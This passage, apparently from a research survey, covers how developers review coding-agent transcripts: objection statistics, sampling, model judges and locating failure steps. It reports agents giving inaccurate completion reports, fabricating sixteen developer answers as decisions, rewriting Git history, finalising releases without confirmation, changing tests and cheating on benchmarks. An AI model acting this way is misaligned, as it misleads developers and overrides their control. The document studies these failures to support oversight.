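Misread intent is closest to the decisions a reviewer hopes to find. The developer who got infinite scroll instead of separate pages had asked only "could we paginate?", and both designs fitted that request. Developers had left a similar gap in the request in 44.10% of the episodes with misread intent, or about 12% of all episodes. That 12% is the best available estimate of how many written objections concern an agent filling a gap the wrong way, and it is well below the share for broken constraints.

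Developers often reveal an agent's inaccurate report in their next message. One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but the developer tried the feature and pasted back a database error about a missing column. In 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

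An agent can overreach by treating a question as a request for a change. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be in landscape. Agents also treated narrow tasks as permission to add infrastructure or restructure the code.

The other three symptoms are more familiar from ordinary debugging. An agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961 from a function that returns 1936. Another blamed a stale cache for build failures that came from the project's own source files. A third joined two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell that doesn't accept it.

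*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on these logs. It surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Overreach looks much more common in the survey than in the logs, but the logs count episodes, while the survey counts developers, including any who have stopped an overreaching agent only a few times.

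In the survey, 57% of developers said they would have preferred the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous over having to intervene, but agents asked the user a question in only about 3% of turns.

### Causes, and how far people agree on them

Causes are harder to identify from a log than symptoms. The largest group, 36.49% of episodes, is "instruction-following failure", which Tang and colleagues use as a residual category for cases where the instruction was clear, the agent did something else, and no more specific mechanism explains it. In another 26.85%, the cause could not be determined. For more than half of the episodes, then, the cause label doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. In the largest group, the developer had already given the instruction, so adding another rule may not help.

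The more specific causes are less common. Underspecified requests account for 15.36% of episodes, acting before looking at the project for 11.11%, and knowingly widening the scope for 9.47%. Losing track of earlier conversation causes only 4.30%, and following a default habit against the developer's stated preference causes 2.44%. The figure for lost context may be low partly because a chat export wouldn't necessarily show that the harness had compacted the conversation.

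To check the model's labels, two researchers independently labeled 100 episodes, compared their results, and agreed on a final set of labels to compare with the model's. They used larger samples to check the labels for where the damage occurred and who solved the problem, because few episodes had either one.

| Label | Agreement between two humans | Model's match with the final human labels |
|---|---|---|
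| Whether the problem was visibly solved | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Who solved it | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Symptom | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Where the damage fell | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Severity of the damage | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Cause | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The researchers agreed on the cause in about two episodes out of three. Their agreement on whether the problem was solved was higher, at 0.92, partly because the answer is "unknown" in nine episodes out of ten, which makes agreement by chance likely. Tang and colleagues report plain agreement because the usual chance-corrected statistic can come out very low when one answer dominates. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain all of the 27-point gap between the two figures, though. A developer's complaint shows what went wrong, but seldom why. Models did no better than the researchers, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreeing on the cause in 60% of the episodes that both labelled.

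### Costs and repairs

According to Tang and colleagues, 90.50% of episodes did no harm beyond extra effort for the developer and lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote the project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. In another, an agent finalised a release without confirmation.

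The 90.50% share of episodes in the effort-and-trust class is probably too high. The model did worst on severity, matching the human verdict in only 64% of the checked episodes. Since it put nine in ten episodes in the effort-and-trust class, most of its mistakes must be there. If the checked sample had the same mix as the rest, the human annotators can have put at most about three quarters of it in that class. The misclassified episodes probably involved easily reversed damage, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed mainly on whether an episode had only wasted effort or had also done damage of that kind.

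Only 9.33% of episodes have a visible resolution. This probably understates the share of problems that were fixed, because developers report failures more readily than successes and often move on without writing that a fix worked. In 91.49% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in 5.52%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching. That may be true, but these percentages are weak support for it, because an episode enters the data only if a developer objected, which excludes mistakes the agent caught before anyone complained.

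Correcting an agent is a burden on the developer even when the code ends up correct. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, as repeatable tasks with a simulated developer who corrects the agent when necessary. It scores the final code and counts the corrections separately, because two agents can produce equally good code while one needs far more correction. Stronger agents generally produced better code and needed fewer corrections.

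### Editor, command line and change over time

Developers who work with an agent inside a code editor object to different things from those who use it on the command line. Editor sessions are shorter (a median of 3 developer messages, against 5) but contain more episodes per turn (0.132, against 0.051). Tang and colleagues connect this to how developers work closely and step by step with the agent in an editor but delegate larger tasks to it on the command line. Editor users complain more about faulty code and have more often made vague requests, while command-line users complain more about broken constraints.

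Damage on the command line also spreads further. It affected the state of the project, for example through a commit to the wrong branch, in 31.03% of damaging command-line episodes and 12.70% of those in editors. It affected systems outside the project in 7.82% and 1.60% of them, respectively. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the interface, because the agents and tasks differed too. Within the SpecStory sessions alone, the differences were in the same direction, but the difference in constraint violations was smaller (44.75% against 32.26%).

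The number of episodes per developer turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the fall may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn and mostly date from the end of that period.

The mix of complaints also changed. Faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank as a share of episodes, while constraint violations and inaccurate reports grew. The share of constraint violations rose in both editor and command-line sessions. The rise in inaccurate reports is much less certain because it isn't statistically significant in either group alone. Since the total fell, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more complaints. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can measure, more than it rewards following a developer's rules. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit if developers write down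 more rules as they gain experience, giving agents more rules to break.

Problems tended to recur from one session to the next. If a session contained an episode, the next session in the same repository contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Some developers may complain more than others, which would produce the same pattern.

### What pushback leaves out

Developers' objections are some evidence of what they want. Kim and colleagues replayed 89 recorded sessions with simulated developers and two versions of Claude Code, one told to avoid the actions the real developer had objected to and one told to repeat them. They scored each replay on how much of the work got done and how many messages the simulated developer had to send. The version that avoided the actions scored better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. However, the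 simulated developers were based on the same recordings as the objections, and with three other simulator designs the advantage was too small to rule out chance.

Developers' objections can also be mistaken. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding sessions in which the user complains about code that works. Standard agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of these complaints, depending on the model. Justified and unjustified complaints can therefore look much the same in a transcript, since an edit may follow either, and a reviewer has to check the complaint against the test results. This applies mainly to failure reports, because a developer can be wrong about whether a button works but can hardly be wrong about which layout they prefer.

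Many objections never appear in the transcript. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for how developers supervise coding agents, includes fixing the code by hand as a normal alternative to instructing the agent again. One participant found it faster to make a change alone than to ask the agent: "I just changed it by myself." Tang and colleagues exclude such cases because their logs don't contain them, and they expect the gaps to be uneven. Developers tend to comment on a broken rule or unrequested work, but may quietly fix a small bug in the editor. The order of symptoms in their results therefore partly reflects which problems developers bother to mention.

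Developers also can't object to a decision they haven't noticed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, but 61% of them often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions.

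*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis by the research group Transluce that includes SWE-chat sessions, describes a case in which an agent's invented decisions went unnoticed until it summarized them. A developer had started a planning procedure in which the agent was supposed to interview them and write down their answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with an empty answer. Each time, the agent made up a specific choice and recorded it as the developer's. It then committed the file and presented a summary of a dozen product decisions. Only then did the developer object, asking where the answers had come from, since nobody had asked them any questions.

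## Choosing which decisions to examine

A developer with a specific complaint knows roughly where to look in a transcript, but one looking for silent decisions doesn't, and usually can't read the whole record. Young's *When Your Coding Agent Doesn't Listen* describes a 29-hour session with Claude that contained 4,038 tool calls. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take more than 11 hours. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied 1,794 command-line runs with over 63,000 steps. The researchers judged manual annotation alone too expensive, so they had a model draft the annotations and people check them against the full transcripts.

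Reviewing agents don't read everything either. When Luo and colleagues gave them access to the full transcript, they retrieved only about 10% of its text. Searching with a language model can reduce the reading, but someone still has to decide what to look for.

### Five criteria

Ullrich and colleagues propose five criteria for choosing which decisions to examine. The table applies them to the invented order export, where the agent left out customers without an email address.

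| Criterion | Meaning | In the order export |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Possible consequences for correctness, safety, security or compliance | The shop's accounts could be missing orders |
| Scope | How many components and people the decision affects | A second file, `legacy/nightly.py`, uses the same export |
| Uncertainty | Gaps or conflicts in the evidence for the decision | The agent never checked that these were test accounts |
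| Reversibility | How hard it is to undo the decision and repair its effects | The code is easy to restore, but someone may already have used the incomplete files |
| Validation effort | Time and expertise needed to check the decision independently | One query on the customer data |

Ullrich and colleagues leave open how to assess the criteria and how to combine them. This is difficult because a reviewer often has to set priorities before anyone understands the consequences, and because the criteria can conflict. For example, a decision with a large impact may also take a lot of effort to check. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that such a decision may still deserve scrutiny if the evidence for it is weak.

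They also warn against treating an agent's confidence as evidence. Early in Young's session, he asked Claude which hooks a tool ran. Claude confidently answered that there were only two and that the tool had no Stop hook. Young objected because this contradicted the tool's documentation. Claude tested again and found the full set, including Stop.

### Estimating the value of reading

The following formula is one way to combine the criteria. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real reviews:

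$$V = p \cdot c \cdot d - t$$

$V$ is the value of reading about a decision, in hours saved. $p$ is the chance that the developer would disagree with the decision, $c$ is the hours lost if nobody notices the disagreement, $d$ is the chance that a reader would catch it, and $t$ is the reading time in hours. Uncertainty raises $p$. $c$ is higher for decisions that have more impact, have wider scope, or are harder to reverse. Validation effort raises $t$, and it lowers $d$ if the reader lacks the expertise needed.

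Suppose the agent has chosen how a system stores its data. There is a 5% chance that the developer would disagree, a mistake would take 40 hours to put right, and a reader who spends 15 minutes on the decision has an even chance of catching it:

$$0.05 \times 40 \times 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.75 \text{ hours}$$

Now suppose the agent has named a group of functions. The developer dislikes the agent's names 40% of the time, renaming them later takes half an hour, and a reader notices nine bad names out of ten in six minutes:

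$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.08 \text{ hours}$$

The developer is eight times as likely to object to the names as to the storage decision, but reading about the storage decision is worth about nine times as much. When time is short, the better measure is the return per hour of reading, which is also higher for the storage decision, at 3 hours compared with 0.8 for the names.

The formula's inputs are guesses, and small probabilities are the hardest to guess. If the chance of disagreeing about storage were 1% instead of 5%, the developer would lose three minutes on average by reading. The break-even point is 1.25%, and few developers could tell whether the actual chance is above or below it. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing very different decisions than for judging ones near the break-even point.

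The formula also works badly for irreversible damage. Tang and colleagues found such damage in very few episodes, so a single team will rarely have enough cases to estimate $p$. It makes more sense to read every decision to delete data or publish a release, whatever the formula gives.

The cost $c$ also grows while the agent keeps working. Young and Claude were extending Capacitor, a tool that records agent sessions, and one feature was meant to nest subagents under the agents that started them. The design assumed that the main agent's transcript contained no signal when a subagent started. Claude designed the feature, put the specification through a review and implemented it in six tasks. Forty turns later, a ten-minute audit of real transcripts showed that they had always contained the signal, and Young had to remove the feature and redesign it.

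If the session's 241 turns took equally long, those forty turns lasted about five hours. A ten-minute audit beforehand would then have been worthwhile if the assumption had more than about a 3% chance of being false. Young calls the loss "multi-day", which would have to include work outside this session. The specification review didn't help, probably because a design can be consistent with a false premise.

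Young's account appears on the blog of Kurrent, the company that makes Capacitor, and promotes the tool's automatic evaluations. Capacitor traced the wasted work to turns 130 to 171, but only after the session had ended. By then Young had complained in the transcript about the repeated design changes. The example is good evidence for checking premises early, but it doesn't show that Capacitor would have caught this one in time.

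### Signals that direct a reader to a place

A reader has to find a decision before estimating its value. Several patterns in a transcript are quick to search for and suggest where to start looking.

One sign of a decision to examine is an assumption in the agent's messages, often marked by a word like "probably" or "should". In the order export, this was the guess about test accounts. The reader then looks for a tool call that tested the assumption. If there is none, the decision scores high on uncertainty. This method finds only assumptions the agent wrote down.

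A failed test followed by a repair shows where the agent had trouble, and it may have left related cases unfixed. Luo and colleagues give an example from FastAPI, a Python library for building web services. FastAPI groups addresses into routers, which can sit inside other routers. The agent had to add a router setting that could be on, off or unset. If the setting was unset on an inner router, that router should follow the outer one. A test of which setting takes priority failed, the agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests in its targeted suite passed. After seeing this sequence, a reviewing agent tested whether the repair also worked for more deeply nested routers. It left the setting unset on two levels, switched it on at the outermost level, and got an error. The code had stored "unset" as "off" when it copied the inner router, so the outer setting had no effect.

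Reverted edits are also useful because they show an alternative that the agent tried, and the alternatives to a decision are usually missing from the record. The reader can see both versions and often the test result that came between them.

A search loop is a long stretch of searching and reading without any edit or test. The agent may not have found what it was looking for, so its next edit could be based on a guess. That makes the edit more interesting to read than the loop.

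Claims that go beyond what the agent checked are easiest to find by starting at the end of the transcript. The reader lists what the agent says it verified in its closing message, then looks for a matching command after the last edit. For example, an agent may have run one test file but reported that all tests pass.

Interruptions show where the developer stepped in, although the reason may have nothing to do with a bad decision. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings in SWE-chat. In many, the developer had interrupted and ended the session before the agent could deliver anything meaningful. In others, the agent had produced work unrelated to the request. Interruptions also help little in finding silent decisions, because the developer was already watching. They are more helpful to a colleague looking for problems across many people's sessions.

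### How much the signals predict

In *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), Shu, Chong and colleagues tested signals of this kind with a program called TraceProbe. They ran five combinations of harness and model on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, for a total of 2,500 runs. TraceProbe converts each transcript into a list of standard actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and applies fixed rules to the list. One rule defines a search loop as at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or validation command in between.

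The table gives the share of runs in which TraceProbe found each pattern. A run succeeded if its final code passed the benchmark's tests. Tasks are easy if people estimated they would take under 15 minutes to fix, and hard if the estimate was over an hour.

| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34.2% | 67.6% |
| Rereading one file without editing it | 34.0% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 51.6% |
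| Repeated failed or reverted edits to one file | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| Claim of completion without a passing check after the last edit | 7.6% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| No recognised check near the end of the run | 63.2% | 58.2% | 60.1% | 63.1% |

Search loops were the clearest sign of failure, but still a weak one. These figures and the overall failure rate of about 27% imply that 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one. Someone who reviewed only runs with a loop would therefore read mostly successful runs.

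Much of the difference also comes from task difficulty. Agents search longer on hard tasks and fail them more often, so loops and failures would occur together even if loops did no harm. If loops were equally common in successful and failed runs of the same difficulty, the published counts would still produce a gap of about 6 percentage points, compared with the observed 15. The three difficulty levels are coarse, so difficulty probably explains more than 6 points. Shu and colleagues therefore treat the patterns mainly as signs of difficulty across a collection of runs, and don't claim that a pattern explains why a particular run failed.

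Some patterns depend more on the harness than on the work. Shu and colleagues also ran Claude Code and another harness, OpenCode, with the same model on 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The two solved a similar share of the tasks, but Claude Code made at least five edits without first recording a structured plan in 49.6% of its runs, compared with 0.4% for OpenCode. A team that switched harnesses could easily mistake this difference for a change in quality. On the harder benchmark, search loops were still more common in failed runs, but repeated failed or reverted edits and unsupported claims of completion were now more common in successful runs.

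Comparing two runs of the same task gave a more specific place to start reading. When Shu and colleagues aligned failed runs with successful ones, they found that the agent in the failed run typically first worked on a different function about 20 steps before the run ended. However, few developers have a second run of the same request to compare, and a different approach isn't necessarily worse.

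These results measure how well the patterns predict failed tests, not whether the developer would disagree with a decision. For instance, an unsupported claim of completion barely predicts failure here, but it is still worth checking because a developer who relied on it was misled even if the code happened to work.

### Why passing runs need reading

Runs that pass the tests can still contain choices that developers reject, and they can also involve poor work. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls a run a "Lucky Pass" if its code passes the tests despite a deficient process. Its dataset has 2,614 runs by eight now-superseded models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 47 tasks with enough passing runs to analyse, 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) were classified as Lucky Passes.

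Sahoo and colleagues merge other passing runs of the same task into a branching map of routes that worked. They then score the run from 0 to 100, mainly on how much of a known route it covers and how orderly its progress is from exploring to editing to checking. A passing run that scores below 47 is a Lucky Pass. The cutoff comes from a pilot with 278 other runs, where a score of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. They rounded it up and applied it to a somewhat different score. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a passing run whose process resembles a failed run's, and a different cutoff would change the 10.7%.

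Some of the 122 runs should worry a developer more than others. In 42 of them, the agent repeated similar attempts until one worked, which wastes time but may still produce acceptable code. In another 41, the agent made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests didn't cover the rest. Developers would most want to find these runs, which make up 3.6% of all passing runs. In 19 runs the agent made a short change without checking it, and in 5 it explored far more than necessary. The remaining 15 took a valid but unusual route and scored worse only because they were different. Excluding them leaves 107 runs, or 9.4% of all passing runs.

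Blind retries were a better clue when the reader considered their length. Each one wasted an average of 11.4 steps in Lucky Passes, compared with 2.7 in the highest-scoring runs.

The rate of Lucky Passes also varied between models, from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, had a rate of 18.7%, and an unusually large share of its Lucky Passes were short, unchecked changes. A team that had stopped reading successful runs because Opus 4.5 was reliable would have had good reason to start again after updating to Opus 4.6. Ten tasks accounted for 63.1% of all Lucky Passes.

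A high process score doesn't mean the developer would agree with the agent's decisions. An agent can explore, edit and test in the right order and still leave a cell empty where the developer wanted "none".

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) measured more directly whether runs were worth reading. Three experts read 300 runs from a benchmark of simulated customer service, without knowing how the researchers had selected each run. They called a run informative if it gave a developer enough evidence to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. They judged 41.3% of the randomly drawn successful runs informative. These weren't coding agents, but the result is another reason to read successful runs too.

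### Random samples as a check on signals

Chen and colleagues drew 100 runs at random, 100 by length, and 100 by simple signals such as rephrased requests, failed tool calls and loops. The experts found 54% of the random runs informative, 74% of the long ones and 82% of those chosen by signals. The difference between length and signals was too small to rule out chance, so a team without tooling could begin with its longest sessions. The experts disagreed fairly often about borderline runs, and the share of the 300 runs that each expert called informative ranged from 57% to 74%.

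Signals therefore save reading time, but Chen and colleagues note that theirs miss runs in which the agent is fluent, behaves normally and is wrong. *EviSearch* (2026), a study of extracting data from clinical trials, found a similar limitation. The researchers had two agents extract the same data and flagged places where the results needed review. The flagged cells made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors. Reviewing them corrected far more errors than reviewing the same number of random cells, but the other 60% of the errors were in unflagged cells.

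Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, recommend keeping some random transcripts in every batch because each targeted method misses some problems. Selecting by user complaints misses problems users don't report, and selecting with a model favours problems the model already recognises. They suggest relying more on random and exploratory reading at first, then shifting towards targeted methods as a team learns what goes wrong.

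Reading runs at random can also be an efficient way to discover kinds of behaviour. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compared four ways of sampling runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, to build a list of behaviour categories. Uniform random sampling needed the fewest batches before new runs added few new categories.

Small random samples often miss rare problems, however. If a problem occurs in 2% of runs, a reader who opens 20 runs at random has a 67% chance of missing it, and would need to open about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a rare problem that the team can already describe, Husain and Shankar recommend searching for signs that tend to accompany it, such as retries or a specific sequence of tool calls.

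A targeted batch doesn't directly show how common a problem is. *Harness-Bench* (2026) therefore records each run's chance of selection. For each combination of model and harness, the researchers drew 20 runs with full marks and 60 without, and a model then classified them. Such a sample can over-represent failures, but researchers can use the recorded chances to correct for that.

Suppose a team has 1,000 runs, of which 900 passed and 100 failed. It reads 20 passing runs and finds unwelcome silent decisions in 4 of them, then reads 60 failed runs and finds such decisions in 30 of them. The raw rate is 34 out of 80, or 42.5%. But applying each group's rate to the whole group gives about 180 passing runs and 50 failed runs, so the better estimate is 230 out of 1,000, or 23%. By this estimate, almost four in five of the affected runs passed their tests, even though most of the affected runs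 the team read had failed.

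## Searching transcripts with language models and tracing a fault to its source

A language model can read a thousand transcripts in the time a developer needs for a few, so it can do much of the first reading. It can look for one kind of behaviour across many runs, which is useful if somebody checks its answers. It can also search a failed run for the step that caused the failure, but models are much worse at this, partly because the answer often isn't in the transcript.

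### From a vague question to a written rubric

Transluce's tool Docent lets developers search transcripts with a language model. Docent's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors* says developers can load runs by uploading a file, writing a custom script or using a library that records calls to the model. They then ask a question in ordinary words, such as why the agent failed.

The question is usually too vague for a model judge to apply. Suppose the developer of the order export wants to know how often agents quietly drop records. It isn't clear whether a run counts if the agent mentioned the omission halfway through. Docent reads through the data and asks the developer questions, then writes a rubric, which Transluce describes as a detailed decision procedure. An invented rubric for this case could be:

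1. Find every edit that makes the program leave out records with missing values.
2. Discard the edits that the developer asked for.
3. Discard the edits that the agent reported in its closing message.
4. If any edit remains, label the run a match and cite the edit and the closing message.

The judge applies the rubric to each run and returns a label, with links to the passages it relied on. The developer should open those passages, because a quotation may be genuine and still not support the label. Step 3 concerns something missing from the closing message, so the developer has to read the whole message.

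Next, the developer labels some runs by hand and compares the labels with the judge's. If the labels differ, either the judge made a mistake or the rubric has a gap. For example, if the judge flags an agent for skipping blank lines in a file and the developer doesn't mind, the developer adds an exception to the rubric. The developer then needs to test the revised rubric on new runs, since it will do well on the ones that prompted the revision.

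One of Docent's first published results, from March 2025, concerned a fault in a test environment. Transluce used Docent on runs of InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators have used to assess cyber risk, and found that GPT-4o was calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised the model's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the method is still worth copying. Transluce found the fault in the transcripts, then fixed it and ran the agent again to measure its effect.

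### Analysis plans

Developers can also have a coding agent do the whole analysis, but that agent will also make decisions it doesn't report. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that the agent may parse data incorrectly or pick examples that support its conclusions, and that neither mistake is apparent in the final output.

An analysis plan is a short Python script that divides the work into steps a person can inspect. A query step selects or counts runs in a restricted form of SQL and always gives the same result on the same data. A reading step sends each selected row to a language model with a fixed prompt. Docent displays the steps with their inputs and results. It can also hold the reading steps until the developer approves them, though users can turn this approval off.

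In Transluce's demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent changes to real projects. The plan's query selected 200 passing runs, and GPT-5.5 then read each one for suspicious behaviour. Finding instances of cheating took about 15 minutes. The query left out failed runs, so the results can't show how often agents cheated overall. Anyone who reads the query can see this exclusion, but a written summary could easily omit it.

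Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the tool's documentation, gives a longer example. The first step selects 100 transcripts, and a small model writes a sentence or two about the agent's mistakes in each. Another query collects the summaries, and a larger model sorts them into 5 to 10 categories. The larger model can only find what the small model was prompted to report, so if the small model doesn't include a silent decision in its summary as a mistake, the decision never reaches the final step.

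Citations have a similar limit. According to Transluce, a step can cite only what it received directly. The larger model can therefore cite a summary but not the transcript behind it. A developer who doubts a category has to trace it back through the summaries to the transcripts by hand.

Transluce also cautions that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably name a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, the developer has the model measure the same thing, such as the time spent exploring files, separately in each run, and then compares the measurements.

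### Validating a judge

Developers validate a judge against gold labels, the answers that people have settled on for a sample of runs. At least two people should first label the sample independently. If they can't agree on what the rubric means, the judge has no stable answer to match. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

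Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) followed this order in *TrajAudit*, which needed a judge to decide whether an explanation of a failed run matched the one written by human experts. Two annotators first rated 180 explanations separately, agreed on 97.2%, and settled the rest by discussion. The judge matched their final labels on 93.3%, close to the annotators' rate of agreement with each other.

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have written the explanations in that sample too. In a later comparison of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro located more faults than Sonnet, but the judge gave Sonnet's explanations the highest marks. Sonnet may explain faults better or be biased towards its own writing. A team that uses one model both to find problems and to grade the findings should include other models' work in its gold labels.

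A judge can also be reliable on broad categories but not on narrow ones. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two Gemini models classify agents' mistakes. The models agreed fairly well on ten broad families (kappa 0.66) but much less on the 88 detailed categories (kappa 0.30), so the researchers drew no conclusions from single detailed categories.

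### When the behaviour is rare

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false flags if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a team has 1,000 runs, and in 20 of them the agent changed a failing test to fit its code without telling anyone. The judge flags 90% of these runs and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Behaviour absent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
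| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 949 runs, or 94.9%, but only 18 of its 67 flags are real, which is a precision of 27%. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the runs, so overall accuracy is a poor guide here. Precision depends on how common the behaviour is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

$\pi$ is the share of runs with the behaviour, $r$ is the judge's recall, and $f$ is the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. If half the runs in the gold set contain the behaviour, the same judge has a precision of 95%. Such a set is useful for estimating recall, because 100 random runs would contain only about two examples, which is too few. But the judge's precision will be lower on ordinary runs, where the behaviour is rarer.

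The flags also exaggerate how common the behaviour is, at 6.7% of runs instead of 2%. If $q$ is the flagged share, a team can correct for this:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

The correction is sensitive to errors in $f$. If the judge flags 4% of clean runs rather than 5%, the same 67 flags imply about 31 affected runs instead of 20.

The judge is still a useful filter, because a developer who reads the 67 flagged runs finds 18 of the 20 cases. Reducing false alarms helps most. If $f$ falls to 1%, precision rises to about 65%. A second pass over the flagged runs can reduce false alarms. In the study by Tang and colleagues, such a pass removed nearly half of the findings.

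Some current models flag far more than 5% of successful runs when the question is open-ended. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) mixed ten successful coding runs with failed ones and asked models to mark the first mistake, if any. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in 8 of the 10 successes. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from pages that hid the outcome, each marked at most one. Successful runs can contain real mistakes, so some of the flags may be right, but a developer who checked every flag would read almost every run.

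### Finding the step that decided a failure

After finding a bad run, a developer usually wants to know which step made it go wrong. Researchers call identifying that step "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark for it, Who&When. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

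Who&When contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents on general tasks such as web browsing. To find the step that caused each failure, Zhang and colleagues had models read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half to search. The best method named the exact step in only about 14% of runs. Reading one step at a time worked better than reading everything at once, which they attribute to models' difficulty in finding specific information in a long text. Yet the runs averaged only 5.2 steps by Wang and colleagues' count.

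Later researchers trained models for the task. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes AgenTracer, which replaces an action in a failed run with a correct one, replays the run, and uses the results to train a model. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), this was a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Who&When Pro instead uses 12,326 runs, each with a single planted error, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Planting an error makes its location certain, but agents' own errors may be harder to spot. On the original Who&When, *DAAF* (2026) reports 48.0% exact-step accuracy for runs by automatically generated agent groups, but 25.9% for runs by handcrafted groups.

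Coding runs are much longer. Wang and colleagues collected 102 failed ones in a benchmark called RootSE, with an average of 51.7 steps and more than 5,000 characters per step. Their method, TrajAudit, works roughly as an engineer might:

1. A model reads the failing test and its error message, and suggests which phase of the work probably went wrong.
2. A program hides every tool result that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "traceback".
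3. An investigating agent reads the shortened transcript, opens hidden results when it needs them, and names a step.

Without the first step, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.3%. Without the second, it fell to 38.2%.

Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on Traverse, a collection of agent runs on coding, terminal and science tasks in which annotators had marked the first mistake. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The annotators agreed well on which step was the first mistake, with a kappa of 0.73, but the models rarely found it.

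| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | Best original method, 2025 | About 14% |
| Who&When, generated agent groups | *DAAF* | 48.0% |
| Who&When, handcrafted agent groups | *DAAF* | 25.9% |
| RootSE, coding | TrajAudit with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% |
| Traverse, coding | Best of six untrained models | 26.8% |
| Traverse, terminal work | Best of six untrained models | 32.3% |

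TrajAudit had the best of these results on long coding runs, at 55.9%, and it named a step within three of the right one in 70.6% of cases. It scored about twice as high as the models tested on Traverse, but it also received the failing test and its output, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Training can also help. Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters that Rahman and colleagues trained on their labels, located first mistakes better than the much larger models.

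RootSE also leaves out the runs in which developers are most likely to disagree with a decision. When a developer dislikes a decision the agent made silently, typically the request was ambiguous and no test failed. Wang and colleagues started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks, then those whose tests checked requirements the task didn't mention. They also kept only runs with exactly one failing test, so that each would have a single decisive error.

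Rahman and colleagues report that in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. A model asked to name the decisive step in such a run can still produce a convincing answer.

### Comparing a success with a failure

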